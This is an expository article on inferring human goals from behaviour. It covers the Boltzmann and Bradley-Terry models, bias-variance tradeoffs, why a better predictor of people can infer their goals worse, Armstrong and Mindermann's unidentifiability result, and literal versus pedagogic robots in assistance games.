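# When a Cruder Model of the Overseer Gives Safer Inference About Goals

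## How a machine infers goals from behaviour

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. When the evidence consists of demonstrations, it is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Researchers are interested in it because goals are hard to write down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum-cleaning robot for cleaning up dirt, and the robot's best plan is to dump the same dirt out and clean it up again. A machine that learned the goal by watching people could avoid such mistakes if it interpreted their behaviour correctly.

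To infer a person's goals from their behaviour, a machine needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person with given goals behaves. The overseer is the person whose actions, corrections or judgements the machine learns from. Suppose the overseer walks past a café and buys a doughnut. They may like doughnuts best, they may have set out for the café and given in to temptation, or they may have believed the café was closed. The action is the same in each case, so the human model determines how much weight each explanation gets. Designers can keep that model simple or build in more of what psychologists know about people, and it is far from obvious which choice leads to safer conclusions about the goal.

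### Rewards, values and beliefs

A reward function gives a number to each outcome or action, according to how much the person wants it. A policy gives the probability of each action in every situation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the usual mathematical setup for both, in which a person moves from state to state and collects reward at each step. Later rewards are multiplied by a discount factor gamma, between 0 and 1, for every step of waiting. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. If crossing a road brings no reward in itself but leads to a meal worth 10 two steps later, and gamma is 0.9, the value of crossing is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1.

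The machine uses Bayes' rule to infer rewards from actions. It starts with a degree of belief in each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the observed action under that candidate, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The action probabilities come entirely from its model of the human. Suppose it assigns equal probability to tea and coffee as the person's goal, and its human model predicts that tea drinkers fill the kettle first on 6 mornings out of 10 and coffee drinkers on 2 out of 10. Seeing the person fill the kettle first raises its belief in tea from 50 to 75 per cent.

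An overseer who plans perfectly for some reward function acts exactly like one who plans as badly as possible for the negative of that function. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that if the overseer might plan in any way at all, every candidate reward function fits the behaviour, however much of it the machine sees. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues describe this result in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019).

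### The standard model of noisy choice

Early IRL methods assumed an overseer who always acts optimally. People slip, and under that assumption one slip can be enough to rule out the goal they really have. Most later work assumes instead that the person is Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational: better actions are more likely, and no action is impossible. Someone with reward function r, in state s, takes action a with probability

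P(a | s, r) = exp(beta × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(beta × Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every available action b. The number beta measures how reliably the person picks what is better. At zero they choose at random, and as beta grows without limit they always take the best action. Researchers often leave beta out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fix it by rule of thumb, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out.

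Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential form from a person who settles for choices that fall short of the best by some average amount. If the machine knows only the size of that shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that assumes the least beyond it (the one with maximum entropy), and a larger shortfall means a smaller beta. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists other justifications, including an account of bounded rationality in which finding the best option takes energy. It also notes that other models of noisy choice are just as plausible.

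With only two options the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (r(A) − r(B)))).

Only the difference in reward matters. In the formulas above, a large beta means reliable choice, but conventions vary. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) divides the difference by beta, so a large beta there means noisy labels.

Now take someone who picks A over B in 9 choices out of 10. The odds are 9 to 1, so exp(beta × gap) must equal 9, and the gap in reward is ln 9 divided by beta. With beta = 1 that comes to about 2.2. With beta = 0.5 it comes to about 4.4, because a person that noisy must want A a great deal to choose it so steadily. Both answers forecast the next choice equally well. They can still lead to different actions. If the machine already knows that supplying A instead of B costs the overseer 3 units, it withholds A under the first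 assumption and supplies it under the second. (Had it inferred the cost from choices too, with the same beta, both figures would stretch together and the decision would stand.)

A low beta also makes each choice weaker evidence when the candidate gaps are fixed in advance. Suppose the machine considers two equally likely possibilities, that A is better than B by 1 unit or worse by 1 unit. After it sees a single choice of A, its belief that A is better rises to 95 per cent with beta = 3, 73 per cent with beta = 1, and 62 per cent with beta = 0.5. Ghosal and colleagues prove the general tendency for belief to concentrate on fewer reward functions as the assumed beta rises. A low beta makes the inferred gap larger only when the machine can adjust the gap to match a known frequency of choices.

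### Where the evidence comes from

Demonstrations are the oldest source of evidence about goals. The overseer drives a car or moves a robot arm, and the machine infers which reward function would have made those movements likely. Preference comparisons require less of the overseer, who only picks between two options. Language models learn from people largely through such comparisons, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give answers scores that account for those choices, and further training pushes the language model towards high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes Bradley-Terry as the widely used model for the scoring step.

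Jeon and colleagues treat both kinds of evidence as choices from a set of options. A comparison has two options, both given to the machine. In a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have taken. Switching a robot off is also a choice, since the person could have let it continue. In such cases the machine has to rely on an assumption about what the options were, and a wrong assumption can make its inference wrong.

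In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and a machine work together and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The human therefore has a reason to teach the machine, which can mean acting less efficiently. For example, making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to show it where the spare beans are. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that how the robot should update its beliefs therefore depends on the human's whole policy, including what the human would have done with a different goal. Early studies of these games allowed around ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) works in an environment with about 10^400 possible goals.

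### More realistic people

Real overseers depart from noisy choice in systematic ways. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) model many of these departures by changing the equation that defines an action's value. Other researchers have added beliefs, attention and teaching to models of the overseer.

| Pattern | What the person does | Typical change to the human model |
|---|---|---|
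| Myopia | Looks only a short way ahead | Plan over a few steps, or lower gamma |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply at first and gently later, so plans unravel | Divide a reward d steps away by 1 + kd |
| False beliefs about the world | Plans for a world that differs from the real one | Replace the true probabilities with the person's own |
| Loss aversion | Minds a loss more than an equal gain | Turn a gain r into log(1 + r) and a loss r into −c log(1 + \|r\|), with c above 1 |
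| Limited attention | Overlooks part of the scene | Plan with an incomplete picture |
| Teaching intent | Picks actions that reveal the goal | Add a bonus for raising the robot's belief in the true goal |

Hyperbolic discounting shows how much such a change can matter. If k is 1 per day, $100 now counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as 55, so the person takes the $100. If both offers are thirty days further away, they count as 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day arrives, the preference reverses. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) gave a machine a model of a person who discounts this way and showed it someone who ended up at a doughnut shop on two outings and at a vegetarian café on one. The machine inferred a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Without time inconsistency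 in the model, it inferred from the same outings that the person prefers doughnuts, and it could explain one outing only as noise.

If a machine's model of a person leaves out a pattern in their behaviour, the machine cannot always make up for it by adjusting the rewards. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) reports a test on 100 simulated drives by a driver with limited attention. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes full attention, could vary the rewards, the noise and the discount rate, but still failed to capture the driving.

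### When the model is wrong

The assumed human model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the overseer's true behaviour. For example, someone might pick A over B nine times in ten, and B over C nine times in ten. In the Bradley-Terry model with beta = 1, each of these preferences implies a reward gap of about 2.2. The gap between A and C is then about 4.4, so the model predicts that A beats C about 99 times in 100. If A actually beats C only 90 times in 100, no rewards for A, B and C fit all three comparisons at any value of beta.

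Skalse and Abate do not expect anyone to remove misspecification entirely, except perhaps in very narrow domains, because that would require a full account of how preferences produce behaviour, which would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. The remaining errors may be serious. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is already known, researchers cannot use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone.

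The data can also fail to show that a model is wrong. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study people who choose repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs and learn from the results. For example, someone playing two slot machines might notice only half of their wins, so that machines paying out 80 and 40 per cent of the time seem to pay out 40 and 20 per cent. An unbiased person whose machines actually pay out 40 and 20 per cent of the time, and who has the same starting beliefs and way of choosing, would make each choice with exactly the same probability. Biechy and colleagues prove that, for fixed distortions like this one, an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than chance at telling the two people apart.

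### What "cruder" and "safer" mean

A human model can be cruder because it has fewer free parameters. With beta fixed at 1, the Boltzmann model leaves only the reward function to infer, whereas Evans and colleagues also infer the person's beliefs, discount rate, noise level and style of planning. A model can also be cruder because it has less strategic depth. A literal robot assumes that the human simply pursues the goal, while a pragmatic robot assumes that the human chooses actions to teach the robot. Finally, a model can be cruder because the machine draws weaker conclusions from each action, as it does when beta is low and the candidate rewards are fixed.

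A simpler model of the human does not always lead to more cautious inferences. Fixing beta at 10 adds no free parameters, yet it lets the machine draw very strong conclusions from a single choice. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave each comparison its own beta and lowered it wherever a language model flagged the annotator's choice as probably reflecting a cognitive bias. Their model of the human is more complex than the standard one, but the machine infers less from suspect answers.

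"Safer" also needs careful definition, because it can mean a higher expected payoff or a better worst case over the goals the overseer might have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rank policies by expected reward. Skalse and Abate compare reward functions by a distance that bounds worst-case regret, the most an overseer could lose when a machine optimises the inferred reward function instead of the true one. The two standards can rank machines differently. For example, a cautious machine might lose 1 unit whatever the goal, while a bold one loses nothing for 95 per cent of goals and 15 units for the rest. The bold machine has the lower average loss, 0.75 units against 1, but its worst case is fifteen times as bad.

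The argument for realistic human models is that people's errors are systematic, so a machine that models them can correct for them. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A machine using a noisy-choice model cannot distinguish whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late, but one that accounts for people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take can. Chan and colleagues found in simulations that treating a biased person as noisily rational can be worse than ignoring their behaviour. If better human models reliably led to better inferences, every advance in psychology would help machines serve people. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) investigate when better models do improve inference in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

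The case against a realistic model of the person is that each added detail is another assumption that may be false. If the machine attributes the student's behaviour to hyperbolic discounting, it might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake and, in the example Shah and colleagues give, delete the draft so that the student can enjoy starting again. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) raise the more general worry that designers who turned to learning because goals are hard to specify may end up having to specify how people behave, which is at least as hard.

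## Why a better predictor of people can be worse at inferring their goals

A model of human behaviour can get better at predicting what people do while getting worse at inferring what they want. Designers therefore can't rely on starting with a rough model and refining it against recorded behaviour until it infers goals well enough. Part of the reason is statistical and applies to any model with adjustable parameters. The other part is that nobody observes a goal directly.

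### Bias and variance

Suppose a machine estimates how much more a person wants A than B, and the true gap in reward is g. The estimate depends on which of the person's choices the machine happened to see. Imagine that it repeats the procedure on many separate samples of choices, and call the average of its estimates m. Any single estimate misses the truth by (estimate − m) + (m − g). Square that and average over the samples, and the cross term disappears, because deviations from an average cancel out. What remains is

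average squared error = (m − g)² + average of (estimate − m)².

The first term is the squared bias, the error that remains however many samples the machine averages over. The second is the variance, which measures how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next. Predictions of new behaviour have a third term for noise, since even a perfect model cannot predict random slips.

In an invented example, the true gap is 1. A crude human model, with beta fixed at a slightly wrong value, gives estimates that centre on 0.7 and typically differ from that centre by 0.2. A rich model must also estimate the person's discount rate and noise level from the same few choices. Its estimates centre on 0.9, which is closer to the truth, but they typically differ from their centre by 0.5.

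| Human model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Total error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.094 |
| Rich | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.035 |

On the small sample, the crude model has half the error of the rich one. Variance shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data, but bias does not shrink, so the rich model becomes more accurate with enough data. In this example, the two models have equal error at about 2.6 times the original sample size.

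Designers therefore have a reason to prefer a crude model when data are scarce, but that reason disappears as they collect more. The table also assumes, in the rich model's favour, that it is nearly right. If the rich model instead attributed a person's behaviour to impatience when the real cause was a mistaken belief about how long the work would take, its bias could be larger than the crude model's. A longer record of behaviour would then only make the machine more certain of a wrong answer, so more data would not remove this second reason to prefer the crude model.

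### Simple rules that beat complex ones

Psychologists who study judgement have argued over the first reason for decades. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, collect cases in which rules of thumb beat methods that use far more information. In their plainest illustration, they fitted polynomial curves to random samples of 30 daily London temperatures from the year 2000. Higher-degree curves, which are more flexible, fitted the samples more closely, but curves of degree 4 predicted new temperatures best. Gigerenzer and Brighton then invented a town whose temperatures followed a curve of degree 3, with noise added. Curves of degree 2 predicted better there than curves of degree 10, even though only the latter can take the shape of the true curve.

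The same thing happens with practical decisions. Someone who uses the take-the-best rule to guess which of two cities is larger checks clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, and decides on the first clue that separates the cities. Tallying counts the clues on each side and gives them all equal weight. Across 20 data sets, both rules predicted new cases more accurately than multiple regression, which estimates the best weight for every clue, although regression better fit the cases it had already seen. Regression used 7.7 clues per decision on average, compared with 2.4 for take-the-best.

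Gigerenzer and Brighton trace these results to variance. They compared take-the-best, which ignores the overlap between clues, with a version that takes the overlap into account, in two artificial environments where both versions have almost no bias. Take-the-best predicted better in one environment and worse in the other, and variance accounted for almost all of the difference both times. So whether a simple rule predicts better depends on the environment, and it helps most when observations are few and noisy.

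Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept the results but not the conclusion that ignoring information can be best. They prove that Bayesian regression turns into tallying as its prior becomes infinitely strong. The prior holds every clue's weight close to zero, with the sign the designer already knows to be correct. As the prior strengthens, all the weights shrink, but the ratios between them approach 1, until every clue counts the same and the data no longer matter. On the same 20 data sets, a prior of moderate strength beat both tallying and ordinary regression every time, whatever the size of the training sample. When Parpart and colleagues reran a contest over house prices, take-the-best beat regression with 20 training cases but lost to it with 100.

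For human models, this means that a designer can use a prior on which beta is probably near 1 and let a long record of behaviour shift the estimate, rather than fixing beta at 1 or leaving it entirely to the data. But the result does not justify using rich models with sensible priors in every case.

More information is guaranteed to help a Bayesian model only if the model is correctly specified, as Parpart and colleagues acknowledge, and models of people are misspecified.

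A model can have many parts without being flexible. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, a 2025 review by Dubova, Chandramouli, Gigerenzer and colleagues, distinguishes models that have few components from models that can fit few patterns. Quantum electrodynamics has many components, but its predictions are so precise that it can fit very little contrary data. Similarly, a human model that includes hyperbolic discounting at a rate fixed in advance is more elaborate than the Boltzmann model but no more flexible. It therefore adds little variance, and whether it helps depends on whether the fixed rate is right. The review also cites recent research in which some very complex models were robust to noisy data, which weakens any simple rule that fewer parameters are safer.

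In most of these contests, the researchers could check the answers against recorded city populations. No such record exists for reward functions, so a designer comparing human models usually has only behaviour to test them on, and will tend to pick the model that forecasts behaviour best.

### Forecasting behaviour and recovering the goal

Milli and Dragan prove with a small example that choosing the model that better predicts people can mean choosing the one that is worse at inferring their goals. Their example uses abstract symbols, which are replaced here with actions in a kitchen. Nine people each want either tea or coffee, and each person either takes a teabag, opens the fridge or grinds beans. Two models of human behavior assign probabilities to these actions.

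| Goal | Action | People who did this | Probability in model 1 | Probability in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Takes a teabag | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Tea | Opens the fridge | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Coffee | Opens the fridge | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Coffee | Grinds beans | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to all nine actions when the goals are known. For model 1 it is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or 64/19683. For model 2 it is (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or 16/19683. Model 1 is better by this measure, with a likelihood four times as high.

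The inferential likelihood ranks the two models in the opposite order. It is the probability that the machine assigns to all nine true goals after it has seen the actions and applied Bayes' rule. In Milli and Dragan's example, the machine starts by assigning equal probability to tea and coffee. Teabags and beans reveal the goal under both models, so only the three people at the fridge affect the comparison. Model 1 makes opening the fridge equally likely for both goals, so the machine stays at 1/2 for each person, which gives 1/8 overall. Model 2 makes opening the fridge twice as likely for coffee drinkers, so the machine assigns 1/3 to the tea drinker's true goal and 2/3 to each of the two coffee drinkers' true goals, which gives 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27 overall. Since 4/27 is about 0.148 and 1/8 is 0.125, Model 2 is better at recovering the goals even though it is the worse predictor.

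Milli and Dragan print the last product as (1/3)(2/3)³, but the exponent must be 2 because only two coffee drinkers open the fridge. An exponent of 3 would give 8/81, or about 0.099, and the example would no longer support the claim.

Bayes' rule shows where the two measures part company:

log inferential likelihood = log predictive likelihood + log prior probability of the goals − log marginal probability of the behaviour.

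The marginal probability is the probability a model assigns to the actions when the goals are unknown. Both models share the same prior, so their inferences differ only through the marginal probability and the probability of the actions given the goals. Model 1 makes the nine actions 4 times as likely as model 2 does when the goals are known, but about 4.7 times as likely when they are not. Bayes' rule divides by the marginal probability, so model 1 does worse at inferring the goals. For a given prior, a model does well at inference only to the extent that knowing the goals improves its prediction of the actions.

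The example has a weakness. Six of the nine people want coffee, but the machine starts out believing that tea and coffee are equally common. Model 2 overstates how strongly an open fridge indicates coffee, which happens to compensate for the prior being too low for coffee. If the machine starts with the correct prior, 1/3 for tea and 2/3 for coffee, the order reverses. Model 1 then leads it to put 1/3 on tea and 2/3 on coffee for anyone at the fridge, for an inferential likelihood of 4/27, or about 0.148. Model 2 leads it to put 1/5 on tea and 4/5 on coffee, for a likelihood of 16/125, or 0.128. Milli and Dragan do not make this calculation, but it follows from their two tables. The reversal is to be expected, because model 1 matches the frequencies in the data exactly, and an exactly correct human model combined with an exactly correct prior gives the best inferences anyone could draw from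 the behaviour.

This example needs a wrong prior, but a better predictor can be worse at inferring goals even when the prior is right, as long as both models are somewhat wrong. Suppose tea and coffee drinkers are equally common and the machine's prior reflects this. Tea drinkers open the left-hand cupboard on 80 per cent of mornings and coffee drinkers on 20 per cent, and both groups hum on 90 per cent of mornings. One human model has the humming right but puts the cupboard figures at 60 and 40 per cent. A second has the cupboard figures right but puts humming at 50 per cent. The first model is the better predictor, giving each morning's behaviour a probability of 0.40 on (geometric) average, against 0.30 for the second. But it gives the person's true goal an average probability of only 0.55, against 0.61 for the second. A realistic human model can likewise gain a great deal of predictive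 accuracy by capturing habits that have no bearing on what people want.

Milli and Dragan suggest that the gap between prediction and inference may explain why, in their data from real people, the more predictive human model recovered goals less well. They also consider fitting a human model to maximise inferential likelihood directly, but note that this is hard to compute because the formula divides by a sum over every possible goal, and that sum changes with each adjustment to the model.

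Fitting a model for inference also requires examples in which the goal is known. Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) study a similar problem in data labelling, where a developer can pay for a few labelled examples or use many unlabelled ones and let a model infer the labels. They find that when the model is misspecified, relying on unlabelled data alone adds a further bias, and they give a correction that provably removes it in certain cases. In reward inference, a labelled example would be a person whose goal an experimenter had set, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but rare elsewhere.

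### Hidden causes in a wrong model

A reward function is a latent variable, meaning it is part of the model but never appears in the data. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* (Steinhardt, 2017) explains why estimates of such variables can be unreliable. If some setting of the model's parameters matches the truth, tuning the model to predict well will lead to that setting, given enough data and some technical conditions. Otherwise, the setting that predicts best depends on where the data came from.

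Steinhardt illustrates this by fitting a straight line to a curve. On the curve y = x², for example, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, but a slope of 5 between x = 2 and x = 3. More data would not bring the two slopes together, so this error differs from overfitting, where too little data lets noise drive the estimate. The linear model has no single correct slope, which is a problem when the slope itself is the thing to be learned, as the reward function is when a machine infers people's goals.

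In another example, closer to goal inference, Steinhardt describes an economist who infers how much people like various drinks from what they buy. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the economist has no record of the temperature. The fitted model may attribute the effect of temperature to something else that varies with the weather. It may also become less certain about everyone's tastes, or move its estimates of those tastes closer together so that chance can explain why people switch drinks. Each change can improve the fit to past purchases, but it distorts the conclusions about what people like. Steinhardt warns that calling a variable in the model "utility" does not make it the consumer's utility.

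Steinhardt and Evans applied the argument to IRL in the same year. They imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A machine that infers that this person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 per cent of the days correctly. A machine that infers the real goal can reach 100 per cent, but if it models the plan slightly wrong and mispredicts two days, it scores 98 per cent, which is lower than the machine that got the goal wrong. The longer people work towards a goal, the less a mistake about that goal reduces the accuracy of daily predictions. Day 100 may also be missing from the data. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a web company may have months of data on a student reading course notes but none on the exam or the job that followed.

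Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own example. In real life, someone studying for an exam behaves differently from someone reading for pleasure, so a machine that understood the goal could make finer predictions and score better. They call this reasonable but point to the history of language modelling. Linguistic theory held that sentences have a tree structure, so researchers expected models with that structure to predict the next word best. Models that used only the preceding few words did better. A correct idea of the underlying mechanism doesn't guarantee better predictions when the rest of the model is rough.

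A richer human model sometimes infers goals better, as in an example from Steinhardt and Evans. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. Doing it lowers her utility by 1 unit, and a machine has to infer how much she values having it done. If Alice were fully rational, she would do the task on the first day or not at all, because waiting gains her nothing. Instead, she puts it off until the last possible day. After six days of delay, a machine that models her as noisily rational assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the machine attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. A second machine, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, never assigns a high probability to her not caring. If the machines had been able to cancel the task on day six, the second would have been safer.

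The richer model in this case allows for both noisy choice and hyperbolic discounting as explanations of Alice's behavior, so the machine stays uncertain for longer. If the model had instead replaced noisy choice with a fixed rate of hyperbolic discounting, the machine would have lacked the protection of that uncertainty and would have misread a person who really did not care.

Steinhardt's remedy is to test a model on many different situations, including ones that an intervention would bring about, rather than on more of the same data. A straight line that fits one part of a curve will visibly fail to fit the next. In a comment on Steinhardt's post, one reader argued that a sufficiently capable learner would not stay with a straight line, but would try other shapes and soon find one that fit. This seems right for curves, but inferring goals is harder because several models of a person can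 fit every situation perfectly and still imply different goals.

### When the human model can fit anything

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that the machine already knows the person's complete policy, so it has nothing left to learn from watching. It has to split that policy into a reward function and a planner. The planner is the rule that turns rewards into actions, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person if together they produce the observed policy.

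Every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because we can choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the machine adopts, some reward function makes its regret (the reward it loses compared with the best policy) at least half of the worst regret possible. Every reward function R has an opposite, −R. The machine's regrets under R and −R always add up to the difference in reward between the best and worst policies for R, so at least one of them is half that difference or more. If the worst possible regret is 10 units, no policy can guarantee a regret below 5.

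Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a learner's preference for simple explanations does not rule out bizarre planners. Theorems of this type often lose their force under such a preference, because it normally rules out bizarre explanations, such as a wildly bending curve through a few points. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any compatible pair has to reproduce the person's whole policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Three absurd pairs come very close to that minimum, because each consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. The table applies them to the graduate student who starts a paper late and misses the deadline.

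| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the student |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour | Zero for everything | Wants nothing at all |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the student does, 0 for anything else | Wanted exactly this, including the missed deadline |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the student does, 0 for anything else | Hates every step and chooses it anyway |

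A machine that accepted the first pair would have no reason to prefer one outcome over another. If it accepted the second, it would help the student miss deadlines, and if it accepted the third, it would try to prevent everything the student does.

Negating both the true planner and the true reward function leaves the behaviour the same and barely lengthens the program. So we cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite by preferring simpler explanations.

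Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of human bias would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as rational, and judgements about that differ between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person when the order of the questions changes.

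The formal results also have a gap, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, one that can express operations such as flipping a sign in a short program, and acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition. Still, building a language to favour the right answer would only hide the missing assumption in it. They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table but should allow mixtures of them.

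The Boltzmann model recovers goals because it rules out nearly every planner in advance, so it is a strong assumption about people even though it has few parameters. A search for the simplest explanation of human behaviour would not lead to it, because the absurd pairs of planner and goal are simpler still.

### Telling a goal from a mistake

The AI researcher Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in 2015 without proving theorems. He posed the "easy goal inference problem", which is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. He considered even this version wide open.

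Christiano argued that predictive accuracy is the wrong target when a machine is supposed to do better than the people it learns from. A perfectly accurate model of an expert only lets the machine imitate the expert. To improve on the expert, the machine has to distinguish behaviour that serves the goal from mistakes, and the model of mistakes lets it do so. He therefore called this model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought. He also doubted that it would be easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

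Christiano made an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act roughly rationally and a simple account of their errors is roughly right. He did not expect this to hold for designing a city or running a company. A crude human model may therefore work well on the tasks researchers usually test it on, yet be inadequate where its conclusions matter most.

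Armstrong and Mindermann themselves offer a good reply to this pessimism. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people infer one another's goals all the time and often agree about them, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which goals are likely. They hope that a minimal set, together with enough data, would be sufficient to infer the rest, and they regard planners that a machine learns by starting from noisy rationality as a promising first attempt.

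Modest assumptions can exclude several wrong readings of a person's goals. For example, the machine can assume that people do better by their own goals than they would by acting at random. This excludes the student who wants nothing, for whom all actions are equally good, and the student who always picks the worst option. It also determines the sign of the reward function, because anyone who does better than chance under R does worse than chance under −R. It doesn't exclude the student who wanted everything exactly as it happened. To exclude that reading, the machine can also assume that people care about outcomes, such as a finished paper or a free evening, and not about performing each particular action for its own sake. The Boltzmann model with a positive beta already favours better actions over worse ones, but it also excludes every systematic error, which makes it a much stronger assumption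 than necessary.

More detailed assumptions about people can also account for their failures. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues) models a person who plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. A machine with this model can infer goals from actions that are far from optimal, including some that end in failure. Limited planning explains why a person might start in a direction that does not lead to what they want.

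Evidence other than behaviour might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same action. An observer who could inspect how Alice decides would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, which would point to her goal. But the observer would still need to know which process in Alice's head represents the cards and which represents Bob, and that again requires an assumption.

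In practice, an observer would watch Alice on other evenings, perhaps when she knew what Bob was holding. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this usually works between people, but only because the observer already assumes a lot about what people want and how they make mistakes. A machine needs similar assumptions. If its designers choose the wrong ones, the human model may still predict everything Alice does, and they won't be able to find the error by checking its predictions.

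## Assistance games: literal and pragmatic readings of human actions

Milli and Dragan compare two human models that differ in strategic depth. In their example, a robot watches a person walk along the pavement beside a lawn and has to infer whether it may cross the grass. The robot already knows that the pavement is allowed. A literal human only wants to get to the other side, so they take the pavement if the grass is forbidden and either route with equal probability if it is allowed. A pedagogic human knows that the robot is learning, so when the grass is allowed they always walk on it to show the robot that it is.

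A literal robot assumes that the person is literal. If it starts out thinking that "forbidden" and "allowed" are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(forbidden | pavement) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

A pragmatic robot assumes the person is pedagogic. A pedagogic person never takes the pavement when the grass is allowed, so the second term in the denominator becomes zero and the robot assigns probability 1 to the grass being forbidden.

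Either robot can be wrong about whether the person is literal or pedagogic. If the person is pedagogic, the literal robot stays unsure about something the person has made plain. If the person is literal and the grass is allowed, the pragmatic robot becomes certain half the time that the grass is forbidden. More evidence cannot correct this error, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. Practical models add noise to prevent this, but a robot that becomes nearly certain after one walk may still need many more walks to abandon that conclusion.

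### Why a person might teach

Earlier models of assistance treated the human as part of the robot's environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games, which make the human a player, and asked how that player should act in front of a robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning. Such a robot makes the best possible use of demonstrations by an expert who acts as if no robot were there. But the researchers proved that an expert facing this robot can sometimes do better by acting differently.

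Their proof uses a game in which a person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each on its own. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that sees two staples will then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 at first but makes the robot's output worth 4.1 more. By the same arithmetic, the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert acting alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced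 users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly, even if they earn less immediate reward.

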